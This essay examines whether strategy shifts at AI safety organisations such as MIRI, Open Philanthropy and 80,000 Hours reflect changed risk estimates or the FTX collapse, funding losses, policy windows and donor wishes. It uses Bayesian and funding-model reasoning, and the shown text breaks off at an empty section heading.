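# Did Their Beliefs Change? Telling Revised Risk Estimates from Money, Politics and Donor Wishes in the Strategy Changes of AI Safety Organisations

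## Why a change of strategy is weak evidence of a change of belief

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Outside the AI companies, much of the work happens in roughly four kinds of non-profit organisation: funders, research institutes, career advisers and campaign groups. The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its grant recommendations go mainly to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Research institutes study how to make AI systems safe, and one of the oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000. Career advisers such as 80,000 Hours steer people towards jobs in the field. Campaign groups press governments and the public for rules on AI or a halt to its development. Some organisations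 fit more than one category, and MIRI now puts campaigning ahead of research.

Many of these organisations have changed strategy since 2022, meaning they have made a lasting shift in what they fund, research or campaign for. MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication during 2023. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it aimed to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks, mainly AI and pandemics, over the next few years. In April 2025 80,000 Hours narrowed its work from a broad range of causes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

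Observers often infer a change of mind from such moves. The organisation turned towards AI, or towards politics, so it must have concluded that AI is more dangerous than it had thought, or closer. There is something to this, since these organisations try to choose their work by where it will do the most good, and the danger of AI is one input to that choice. But the other inputs moved a great deal in the same years:

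- During 2022, Meta's share price falls. Open Philanthropy's available assets drop by about half over the year, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, puts much of the swing down to Meta stock.
- In November 2022, FTX fails. The founder of this cryptocurrency exchange had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks.
- On 30 November 2022, OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Over the following months AI catastrophe becomes a subject for newspapers and legislatures.
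- On 14 June 2024, Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, passes on the news that the foundation will stop funding a handful of areas.
- On 19 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic lists its shares, raising $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Shareholders who want to give to AI safety gain a public market for their stock.

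The losses of 2022 and the listing of 2026 are money shocks, sudden changes in the funds available to an organisation or its field. ChatGPT opened a policy window, a period in which governments and the public are unusually open to action on an issue. The Good Ventures exits involve donor pressure, the effect of a donor's wishes, stated or only anticipated, on a recipient's choices. Any of these could change an organisation's strategy without anyone in it changing their mind about the danger.

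### Which belief?

"They changed their minds" is also ambiguous. The leaders of an AI safety organisation have a view on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe (their risk estimate) and on when AI will reach a given level, such as AGI (their timeline). They also have views on whether technical research can make AI safe, whether governments will act, and how much other donors will spend. A change in any of these views can justify a new strategy, but belief revision here means a change in the risk estimate or the timeline. The other views concern what is worth doing about the danger.

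In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had turned to policy because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because the reception of its public arguments had made it more hopeful about policy. Harlan Stewart gave the same two reasons in the institute's newsletter. The update also reports something closer to a change of belief. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some staff more than they had expected, and they came to think it more plausible that world-destroying AGI needs few or no further algorithmic advances. But MIRI's timelines were already short, and on balance it thought the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. So an observer who took the new campaigning as a sign that MIRI's overall outlook had worsened during 2023 would have been wrong, at least on MIRI's own account, because it had slightly improved.

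The categories overlap. Someone who loses faith in technical research, and changes no other opinion, should also raise their probability of catastrophe, because one route to safety now looks less likely to work. It still helps to ask what caused the revision. The cause might be years of disappointing research or a surprisingly capable new model, and people who watch these organisations for clues about AI are mostly looking for the second kind of evidence.

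At 80,000 Hours, AGI timelines did change. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives as a reason that AGI could plausibly arrive within the next decade, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years before. It also gives a policy-window reason, the chance to influence AGI before laws and norms settle. The move cannot show that the organisation changed its ranking of problems, because it had put AI first since 2016.

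A steady strategy is also poor evidence of steady beliefs, because an organisation's timeline can lengthen without any visible change in its strategy. Until January 2026 the same 80,000 Hours page referred to AGI by 2030. In a note on the page, 80,000 Hours now explains that it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It kept its strategy, as it had led people to expect by setting a fairly high threshold for changing course again.

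Open Philanthropy also planned to spend more partly because, as Berger explains, it expected far less future funding for catastrophic risks from other donors after FTX failed. This made its own grants in that area look more valuable. A changed forecast about other donors is not evidence of a changed belief about AI.

The economist Charles Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices usually fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers in experiments often offer half, which experimenters took as evidence of a preference for fairness.

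Manski constructs six hypothetical proposers by combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations. Each proposer cares either about their own payoff alone or equally about both players' payoffs, and holds one of three views on how the chance of acceptance rises with the size of the offer. Four of the six offer exactly half, including two purely selfish proposers who expect smaller offers to be rejected too often. The offer alone therefore doesn't show which kind of proposer made it. An organisation's strategy is ambiguous in the same way, and depends on more unknowns. Manski recommends asking people directly for their probabilities.

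### How much a rival cause takes away

A change of strategy is still some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone sees the change, that the organisation revised its beliefs. Let *a* be the chance of the strategy change if it did, and *b* the chance if it did not. Then

$$P(\text{revised} \mid \text{change}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.1, so organisations seldom make such a move without new beliefs. An observer who starts at even odds ends up 89% confident that beliefs changed (0.8/0.9). If a funding shock or a policy window would tempt many organisations to make the same move anyway, raising *b* to 0.6, the same observer ends up only 57% confident (0.8/1.4). The next table uses more of these illustrative figures, varying *b* and adding an observer who began with more doubt.

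| Chance of the change without belief revision | Conclusion from a prior of 50% | Conclusion from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 57% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 20% |

In the bottom row the change is as likely without belief revision as with it, and the observer learns nothing.

A policy window should raise *a* as well, since newly alarmed leaders will be even keener to move when politicians are listening. But *a* is already 0.8, so it can't rise much. Raising it to 0.9 gives a 60% probability that beliefs changed, and even raising it to 1 gives only 62.5%. The window weakens the evidence almost entirely by raising *b*.

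The direction of a financial shock also matters, because a change of strategy is better evidence of a change of belief when it goes against financial pressure than when it follows it. For example, an organisation might expand its AI work just after losing a large part of its own money. If the probability of that expansion were 0.5 with a change of belief and 0.05 without one, seeing it would raise the probability of a change of belief from 50% to 91%.

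A cutback is also weak evidence that an organisation's beliefs have changed. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, pandemic preparedness and related work, citing FTX's troubles and its own reduced capital. It said in the same statement that it still expected to spend billions of dollars on these areas over the coming decades, so it would have been a mistake to infer from the pause that it had come to think AI less dangerous.

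### Causes that act together

The drop from 89% to 57% is an example of what researchers on probabilistic reasoning call explaining away. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) illustrate this in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*. Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, and he may be getting a cold or be allergic to a cat. When he notices small paw-prints on the furniture, a cat becomes more likely and a cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog bark next door. The dog accounts for the paw-prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold more likely again, although Harry's health hasn't changed.

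Explaining away does not always occur, however, and Henrion and Druzdzel give the exact condition for two possible causes that arise independently. Once the effect has been observed, learning that one cause was present lowers belief in the other if the chance of the effect with both causes, multiplied by its chance with neither, is less than the product of its chances with each cause alone. With the figures above, and a chance of 0.9 when belief revision and a policy window coincide, the first product is 0.09 and the second is 0.48, so learning of the policy window makes belief revision less likely.

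When the first product is larger, the effect reverses. Their example is smoke, which requires both flammable material and a source of ignition, so once smoke is seen, finding one makes the other more likely. Some strategy changes may work the same way. Leaders have little reason to campaign unless they are both alarmed and have an audience. Suppose the chance that an organisation turns to campaigning is 0.8 when new alarm and a policy window coincide, 0.1 with either alone and 0.05 with neither. If a change of belief was as likely as not beforehand, then after the turn its probability would be 67% if no window had opened and 89% if one had. A policy window can therefore weaken or strengthen the evidence for a change of belief, depending on how the organisation makes decisions, which can't be inferred from the turn alone.

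An organisation's leaders may need to be alarmed to campaign, but their alarm need not be new. MIRI had thought the situation dire for years before it found a receptive public, so its campaigning is good evidence that its leaders believed in the danger but much weaker evidence that they had recently revised their estimate of it.

The assumption of independence also fails for the most important event on the list, the arrival of ChatGPT and the models around it, which opened the policy window and also changed some minds directly. Berger writes that rapid advances led him to expect more transformative outcomes from AI and to attach more importance to avoiding bad ones, while some colleagues, who had already thought such breakthroughs highly probable, were less surprised. An observer should therefore raise the prior for belief revision after November 2022, perhaps from 50% to 70%. With *a* at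 0.8 and *b* at 0.6, a strategy change then raises the probability to 76%. Of the 26-point rise from 50%, 20 points come from the release of ChatGPT, which everyone could see, and six from the organisation's own move.

### Timing and direction

Two causes of the same change of strategy may explain different things about it, one its direction and the other its timing. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, judged in December 2020 that its 2017 research push had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Discouragement about research explains why MIRI was already leaving its old course. The public response of 2023 explains when the change came and partly why MIRI turned to politics, which had looked much less promising before. Without that response, MIRI would probably have left its research programme anyway, but later or for something else. A revised belief about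 the danger need not have contributed to either the direction or the timing, although GPT-4 may have added some urgency.

At 80,000 Hours, a change of belief bears mainly on the timing of the move. The organisation has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, which set the direction long before the move. Shorter timelines are a reason for acting in 2025, but the timing has another possible explanation. 80,000 Hours appointed a permanent chief executive in January 2024, after a long interim period that followed the FTX collapse, and separated from its parent charity on 1 April 2025, the same month as the announcement. An organisation that has just gained settled leadership and its own board may take up a decision it would otherwise have left for another year.

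## How a funder's budget responds to beliefs, money and opportunity

A funder's change of strategy usually affects how much it spends, and a small model can show how far new beliefs, new wealth and other donors' plans would each move that amount. In the model, AI safety work is worth *V* times the logarithm of the field total, which is the amount all funders together spend on the cause. *V* is the risk estimate times the chance that the work succeeds times the stakes, meaning how much good averting a catastrophe would do.

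Let *x* be what the funder spends and *O* what everyone else spends. One more dollar then does *V*/(*O* + *x*) of good, so each dollar achieves less as the field grows. The funder also has a cost-effectiveness bar, the least expected good per dollar that it requires before it makes a grant. From here on *b* stands for this bar and no longer for a probability. The funder keeps giving until the next dollar would only just clear the bar:

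$$\frac{V}{O+x}=b, \quad\text{so}\quad x=\frac{V}{b}-O$$

This simplification is close to how the largest funder has described its own budgeting. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger calls the approach "marginalist". If an extra dollar would do more good in one area than in another, money should move to the better area until the difference disappears.

The assumption of logarithmic returns needs more defence. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* models a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and is not strongly linked to the good done by solving them. If people solve the easiest problems first, they will find about as many that cost $1 million to $10 million as cost $10 million to $100 million. Solving either group does about the same amount of good, but the second costs ten times as much.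 Each doubling of resources therefore adds roughly the same benefit, which is what logarithmic returns mean. Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and AI safety may still be near its beginning.

### Several ways to double a budget

Suppose *V*/*b* is 400 and other funders spend 200, in millions of dollars a year. The funder then gives 200. The table shows what it would give after each of five changes.

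| Change | *V*/*b* | Others spend | Funder spends | Field total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 400 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Other funders leave | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| *V* rises by half | 600 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Bar falls by a third | 600 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Other funders leave and bar rises by half | 267 | 0 | 267 | 267 |
| Other funders leave, *V* and bar both rise by half | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

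Four of the five changes double the funder's spending, but only two of those four involve a higher *V*. We can therefore infer very little about the funder's beliefs from the budget alone.

The field total can sometimes help. If the other funders leave, the funder replaces their money and the total stays at 400, whereas a higher *V* alone raises it to 600. If the funder doubled its budget and the whole field grew by half, an observer could rule out simple replacement but still couldn't tell a higher *V* from a lower bar. A funder whose fortune grows can lower its bar, accepting less good per dollar, and a bar that falls by a third produces the same figures as a *V* that rises by half.

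A flat total doesn't prove that beliefs stayed the same either. In the last row *V* has risen by half, but the higher bar cancels this out, and the result looks the same as replacement. When the other funders leave and only the bar rises, the funder spends a third more on a field that has shrunk by a third, so someone who followed only this funder would think that AI safety was expanding.

A shorter timeline can also raise spending without changing *V*. A funder that has set aside $2 billion for AI safety and expects AGI in ten years might spend $200 million a year. If it comes to expect AGI in five years, it may spend $400 million a year from the same pot, which in the model means accepting a lower bar now. The funder has revised a belief, but a windfall could produce the same AI spending figures. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that, with timelines seemingly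 shorter, a central and open question was whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster.

*O* also has to be the amount the funder *expects* others to spend, which can differ from what they spend now. Suppose the funder expects other donors to reach 200 a year soon, although they now give only 50. It holds its own giving at 200 to leave them room, and the field receives 250. If those donors then stop giving altogether, the funder raises its own giving to 400 and the observed total rises by 60%, with no change in *V* or the bar. A naive version of the field-total test would count this as a belief revision. Open Philanthropy was in something like this position before FTX failed, since it expected FTX's Future Fund to grant tens of billions of dollars eventually, far more than the fund ever paid out.

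### How much depends on the curve

The logarithmic model is the case *η* = 1 of a more general one, in which the next dollar does *V*/*T*^*η* of good. Here *T* is the field total and *η* sets how quickly returns diminish. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives curves of this kind by assuming that opportunities follow a power law, with few excellent ones and ever more as quality declines. According to the post, Open Philanthropy used *η* = 0.375 in 2021 to model giving to GiveWell, a group that recommends global health charities. That value gives a much flatter curve, on which good opportunities run out more slowly.

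On either curve, the value of the next dollar depends only on the total, so a funder with a fixed bar replaces lost money dollar for dollar. The size of the response to any other change depends heavily on the curve. For example, if the total starts at 400 and *V* rises by half, the new total is 600 on the logarithmic curve and about 1,180 on the flatter one.

This matters most to anyone trying to infer a funder's beliefs from its budget. If a funder doubles its spending from 200 to 400 while other funders' spending stays at 200 and the bar doesn't change, the logarithmic model implies that *V* rose by 50%, while the flatter curve implies a rise of only 16%.

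It isn't clear which curve suits AI safety. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt still favoured his own assumption for how hard it is to find important research breakthroughs. But he thought a power law might fit opportunities to *fund* research, because a lot of mediocre research could be available.

### What happens to the funder's other causes

A funder with a fixed budget has to raise the bar whenever one of its causes becomes more attractive, although this section has so far treated the bar as moving independently of everything else. The funder's other causes then lose money, so an observer can also check whether their funding was cut.

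Let the funder have 500 to divide between AI safety and global health. Set *V* at 400 for each cause, and let others spend 200 on AI safety and 100 on global health. The budget runs out exactly when the bar equals the sum of the two *V*s divided by all the money in both fields:

$$b=\frac{V_1+V_2}{B+O_1+O_2}=\frac{400+400}{500+200+100}=1$$

where *B* is the funder's budget. The next table shows what three changes do to this division.

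| Change | Funder's AI spending | AI field total | Funder's health spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| *V* for AI rises by half | 280 | 480 | 220 |
| Other AI funders leave | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Budget grows by 200 | 300 | 500 | 400 |

AI spending rises in all three cases, but health spending and the size of the AI field now distinguish them. New wealth raises health spending too. Health spending falls in the other two cases, but the AI field grows when *V* for AI rises and shrinks when other AI funders leave. A budget-constrained funder also responds less to a new belief than a funder with a fixed bar. A 50% rise in *V* doubled AI spending with a fixed bar, but raises it by only 40% here.

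If new donors arrive in global health, the funder can move money from health to AI. This again looks like a higher *V* for AI unless the observer checks total funding for health from all donors, which will have gone up. A decision to spend sooner on AI, but not on other causes, could also be mistaken for a higher *V*.

Coefficient Giving's recent growth looks mostly like the bottom row of the table, since it went into 2026 with larger budgets for nearly all its funds. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it is on track to give $2 billion during the year, and *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) announced a large new commitment from it to global health. A funder that had only become more worried about AI would be unlikely to give so much more to malaria nets. Its AI budget may still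 have grown for more than one reason, and its money no longer comes from a single source. Berger warned in 2025 that different donors bring different preferences, so the division of money between causes had become less of a reflection of his organisation's own unconstrained judgement.

### Which kind of AI work grows

A rise in *V*, even if measured correctly, doesn't show which of its factors rose. Doubling the risk estimate has the same effect in the model as doubling the chance of success, because the two enter only as a product. But the chance of success differs between kinds of work, while the risk estimate is at least roughly the same for all of them.

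Suppose the field spends 240 on technical research and 160 on policy, and that the returns to each follow a separate logarithmic curve, with the same bar for both. If the risk estimate rises by half, spending on technical research rises to 360 and spending on policy to 240. The total is 600, and the ratio of technical research to policy is still three to two. Suppose instead that a political opening makes policy work 2.25 times as likely to succeed. Policy spending rises to 360 and technical research stays at 240, so the total is again 600, but the ratio is now two to three.

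The years after 2023 provide a real example of this composition test. Berger reported that there was less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and cited the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill as one sign of this. Coefficient Giving then raised its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, while its total giving grew by only a little over half. Berger explained that technical work now had a better chance of success. Experimental safety research had become more tractable because researchers could test predictions about dangerous behaviour on models capable enough to show it, and the field was now short of money and people rather than useful research directions.

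The pattern fits that explanation better than it fits a general rise in alarm, although a proper test would need the policy figures for the same two years. Some of the jump was also overdue. Berger thought technical spending had been too slow in 2024, partly because senior staff were hard to hire and partly because disappointing returns on earlier grants had made the organisation slow to notice that prospects had improved. A budget increase can therefore reflect a change that happened in an earlier year.

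The test can fail even with complete grant data, because a more capable model can both make technical research easier and convince people that the danger is greater. Spending on technical research then rises for both reasons and spending on policy for only one, and the resulting shift towards technical work hides the change in the risk estimate. A new belief also does not always raise spending on all AI work equally. A funder that comes to expect AGI within three years may cut research that needs ten, and one that becomes more worried about theft of AI models may spend mainly on computer security.

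A shortage of staff time can keep a funder's budget from changing when its beliefs do. In the March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that people with short AGI timelines had predicted recent years much better than he had, and that rapid progress increasingly looked to him like the default. He also wrote that Coefficient Giving's AI spending might not increase dramatically in 2026, because its staff would have to choose between making more grants to existing groups and building new ones that could use more money later. Someone who looked only at the 2026 budget could miss this clear change in his beliefs.

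### Why choices alone do not reveal a probability

Composition might help separate risk from tractability, but it cannot separate risk from stakes, because both are common to all AI work. A funder that puts the risk at 10% and the stakes at 100 has the same *V* as one that puts the risk at 5% and the stakes at 200. The two would make the same grants wherever the bar was set and whatever other donors did. The second kind of funder is plausible. Berger told Smith that his organisation first took up AI safety because it saw a low probability of a very large outcome.

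Decision theorists know a general version of this problem. In Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, a person chooses between acts without knowing which state the world is in, and each act has a consequence in every state. If the person's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, they maximise expected utility for some utility function and exactly one set of probabilities. It therefore seems that anyone who saw enough of the choices could infer the person's beliefs.

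This uniqueness depends on giving each consequence the same utility in every state. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that this is a tacit convention, not implied by the axioms, so the probabilities derived from a person's choices need not represent what the person believes. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, show that the probabilities are no longer unique if utility can vary with events, even within Savage's framework.

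Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a short proof. Let *μ*(*s*) be the probability that someone assigns to state *s*, let *u*ₛ be their utility function in that state, and let *f*ₛ be what act *f* yields there. Take any other probabilities *μ̃*(*s*), as long as none of them is zero. Then

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,u_s(f_s)=\sum_s \tilde\mu(s)\left[\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s(f_s)\right]$$

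The left side is the act's expected utility for the original person. The right side is its expected utility for a second person, who has different probabilities and whose utilities, in the square brackets, differ by just enough to compensate. The two sides are equal for every act, so both people rank all acts in the same order, and nobody could tell them apart even from a complete record of their choices. The two imaginary funders are a simple case, in which one assigns half the probability and twice the stakes that the other does.

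Tsakas illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness from which he may recover. In the 2023 draft of the same paper, Tsakas supposes that she is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. She would lose $10,000 if he recovers and gain a net $90,000 if he does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think there is a 10% chance that he stays paralysed. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If a dollar would then be worth three times as much to her, her indifference implies that she thinks the chance he stays paralysed is 25%.

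Savage wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that the difficulty was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Bets are the usual way to measure beliefs from behaviour, but they work especially badly when the outcome is a disaster. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win an election and thinks the victory would ruin her country so badly that she wouldn't care about any money she won from it. Her bets would mislead anyone who used them to predict the result. Bets on human extinction are an even worse measure because nobody could collect the winnings, so someone who refuses to bet that AI will kill everyone may still think it quite likely.

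Tsakas proposes a partial way out, which is to add a second uncertain question that is related to the first but in which the person has no separate stake. Suppose the sick husband has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he recovered, she doesn't care which he took. She can therefore bet on which it was, first assuming he recovered and then assuming he didn't, without her feelings about his health distorting the odds. Her probability of recovery can be calculated from those odds and the known even chance, provided she thinks the drug makes some difference to his recovery. A researcher might devise such a question for a funder's leaders, but would have to put it to them specially, because a list of grants contains nothing like it.

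These results strengthen Manski's case for asking people for their probabilities. He wants to combine data on choices with stated expectations, so that analysts can check assumptions they would otherwise have to make. His work on education shows that an analyst who is mistaken about how students form their expectations of earnings may conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings at all. An observer of Open Philanthropy who didn't know how much it expected from FTX could make a similar mistake. For people who can't put a single number on an event, Manski suggests asking for a range.

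In the budget model, a stated risk estimate would supply exactly the missing information. If *V* is known and the leaders put the risk at 10%, the rest of *V* must come from tractability and stakes. Baccelli notes that economists like the indirect method because it is meant to find the beliefs people are ready to act on. A stated probability is not guaranteed to be such a belief, and how far to trust one is a separate problem.

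### Open Philanthropy's reasons for its 2024 reallocation

In March 2024 Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for how it balanced funding between global catastrophic risks and global health and wellbeing, but it gave no probabilities. The global health and wellbeing portfolio, which ranges from malaria to farm animals, had received roughly 70% of the organisation's funding through 2022. At the end of that year, Open Philanthropy began an internal review to recommend to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz how to divide their money between the two portfolios. Berger explained the outcome by describing the main changes in the organisation's circumstances.

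Berger began with the organisation's loss of assets in 2022, about half of which it had since recovered. A poorer funder must raise its bar, which is a reason to spend less on everything, but Berger argued that it should cut health spending more. Health grants cluster around the bar, so a small rise disqualifies many of them, whereas catastrophic-risk grants are widely spread, with some far above the bar and others far below. The size of this effect depends on the curve. Doubling the bar halves the field total if returns are logarithmic, but cuts it by 84% on the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy had used for GiveWell. The organisation did roughly double its health bar, and it cut its giving to GiveWell's charities from $350 million in 2022 (Berger, 2023, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*) to $100 million a year. GiveWell's success with other donors was another reason for the cut.

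This argument can explain a rise in the share of money going to catastrophic risks but not in the amount, because a higher bar for funding lowers spending in both portfolios.

Open Philanthropy had expected so much money from the FTX Future Fund that FTX's collapse cut its forecast of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Where it has no clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns, so that 1% less money in a field makes the next dollar about 1% more effective. Berger concluded that the value of an extra dollar had more than doubled. It is safe to infer that the value rose, but the size of the rise depends on the assumed returns curve. With *η* at 0.375, halving the total funding in a field raises the value of the next dollar by about 30%.

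Taken at face value, the FTX factor could justify the whole planned doubling of catastrophic-risk spending. If the expected total fell by more than half, the lost money exceeded everything that remained, including Open Philanthropy's own contribution. Open Philanthropy would therefore have had to more than double its giving to replace all of the lost money at the old funding bar, even if its views on AI had not changed.

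But Open Philanthropy raised its bar for catastrophic-risk grants after FTX failed, and decided in its review to keep it there. Berger's example was the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event space near Oxford. Open Philanthropy had agreed to fund it when FTX's promises made money look plentiful, but by 2024 such a grant would no longer have qualified. If the bar rose by half, the loss of the other funders would justify only a third more spending, as the first table shows, and doubling spending would also require *V* to rise by half. Inferring a change of belief therefore depends heavily on how much the bar rose, which Berger did not say.

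Even if *V* had to rise, it could have risen for reasons other than a higher risk estimate. Berger estimated that the set of catastrophic-risk opportunities above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year because more people were working on these problems, although there were early signs of a slowdown. Two years at that rate would more than double what the organisation could fund without lowering its standards. The doubling was also conditional on finding enough good grants, so it reflected both a forecast about recruitment in the field and a judgement about danger.

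Berger considered AI's new prominence the most complicated factor, and assessed it by the organisation's usual criteria of neglectedness, tractability and importance. On neglectedness, he saw more attention to AI risk but still little philanthropic money for it from other funders. In the model, the added attention does not weaken the case for giving, because *O* measures only money. On tractability, he pointed to new legislation, international meetings and government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. Governments were considering measures that had recently seemed out of the question.

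Berger reported a change in his own beliefs about AI only under importance, after advances that had surprised some of his colleagues less. Coefficient Giving's later letter helps explain why they surprised him more. He had spent most of his career there on health and wellbeing, and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He had also become sole chief executive in 2023. A sceptic who comes to share his colleagues' view may change the budget substantially if he now runs the organisation. But for outsiders asking whether the experts have become more worried, his change of mind is weaker evidence than a revision by the colleagues who had been right.

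The composition test can't show whether the doubling reflected the FTX argument or a higher AI risk estimate, because Berger announced it for catastrophic risks as a whole. Separate targets for AI and pandemic work would have helped, since the FTX argument applied to both while a higher AI risk estimate would have favoured AI alone. Spending in 2023 doesn't help either, because it had hardly increased. The expansion that year was mostly in hiring, after catastrophic-risk grants had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the staff who made them had only doubled.

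Berger's earlier account of the review, from May 2023, emphasised different reasons. He said the organisation had decided in autumn 2022 to reconsider how it divided its money because its catastrophic-risk programmes could now absorb more, and because its losses had made the trade-off between portfolios more direct. He did not give new beliefs about AI as a reason for starting the review, but they could still have influenced the result, since the review continued through a year of striking progress in AI.

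Neither account shows how much each factor mattered. Berger wrote that the factors favoured catastrophic risks on balance, but he did not say how large the increase would have been if FTX had survived, if governments had stayed uninterested, or if his own view of AI had not changed. He gave no risk estimates, his own or anyone else's, from before or after the review.

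## Sudden losses: the FTX collapse and the fall in Meta's shares

In 2022, Open Philanthropy's assets fell with the stock market, and the FTX collapse eliminated a second large funder that Open Philanthropy had expected to share the work. News about AI caused neither loss, so together they are a good test of how far money alone can change a strategy.

### The Future Fund's nine months

The FTX Future Fund launched in late February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Its staff took AI risk seriously enough to offer prizes for arguments that would change their minds about it. But only $20 million of the $132 million the fund had awarded by June went to AI projects, compared with $30 million for work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes, and $34 million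 for building up effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

The fund paid some of its grants in instalments, so outsiders could only guess how much had reached the recipients. One guess at the time was $100 million of the $190 million pledged. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, more than a hundred times what the fund had awarded by September. When FTX failed, grantees lost money they were counting on to pay salaries, while Open Philanthropy could no longer expect the fund's future giving.

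The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

Grantees could not rely on keeping money they had already received, because the managers of FTX's bankrupt estate tried to recover what they could for creditors. In October 2023 the managers sought a subpoena for information from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that had received at least $6.5 million from FTX the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Effective Ventures, the parent charity of 80,000 Hours, paid the estate $26.8 million, as much as it had received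 from FTX in 2022.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees stranded by FTX's collapse who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. It was also willing to consider groups that had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside for creditors. But it held them to the same standard as other applicants and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. Berger later wrote that the applications had led to strong opportunities, but didn't say how many grants resulted.

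### The pause and the new bar

Open Philanthropy's pause on most new catastrophic-risk commitments lasted less than two months. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, described how the pause ended. The organisation then called its catastrophic-risk portfolio "longtermist".

The staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders, by asking which of any two they would choose if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers. They also calculated how much they could spend each year if their capital had to last 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in 20 years, and spending 5.5% would exhaust it in 50. They then chose a bar that would keep spending sustainable.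 They would fund grants in the top four tiers, and those in the fifth under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

This procedure did not directly use any new estimate of AI risk. Karnofsky wrote that in theory he would prefer to estimate the value of each grant, perhaps by how much it reduced the probability of an existential catastrophe, but none of the several attempts he had seen had produced recommendations he trusted enough to act on. Beliefs about AI could still have affected the ranking, for instance by moving AI grants above biosecurity grants, but the budget set the bar. The procedure also used a planning horizon of 20 to 50 years within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which seems an unlikely choice for people who had just concluded that AGI was imminent.

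About 40% of Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants from those 18 months, by value, would have cleared the new bar outright, or about 70% if the fifth tier is included. Karnofsky's best guess for the share was 55%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the bar rose, which Berger left out of his account of the 2024 reallocation. If returns are logarithmic and Open Philanthropy's grants were typical of the field, a bar that only 55% of past spending would clear is about 1.8 times as high as the old one. In the earlier example, a funder provides $200 million of a field's $400 million. If the other funders leave and the bar rises by this much, the funder gives $220 million, an increase of 10%. The result ranges from a 20% cut if only 40% of past spending would clear the bar to a 40% increase if 70% would. Karnofsky expected catastrophic-risk funding to be "flat or up" in the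 coming years.

On these assumptions, the loss of FTX, combined with the higher bar, falls well short of explaining the doubling that Open Philanthropy announced in March 2024. But growth in the number of good projects could make up the difference. Even at 35% a year, well below Berger's estimate of 50%, two years of growth would increase $220 million to about $400 million without any change in anyone's risk estimate.

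### How a poorer funder can tilt towards AI

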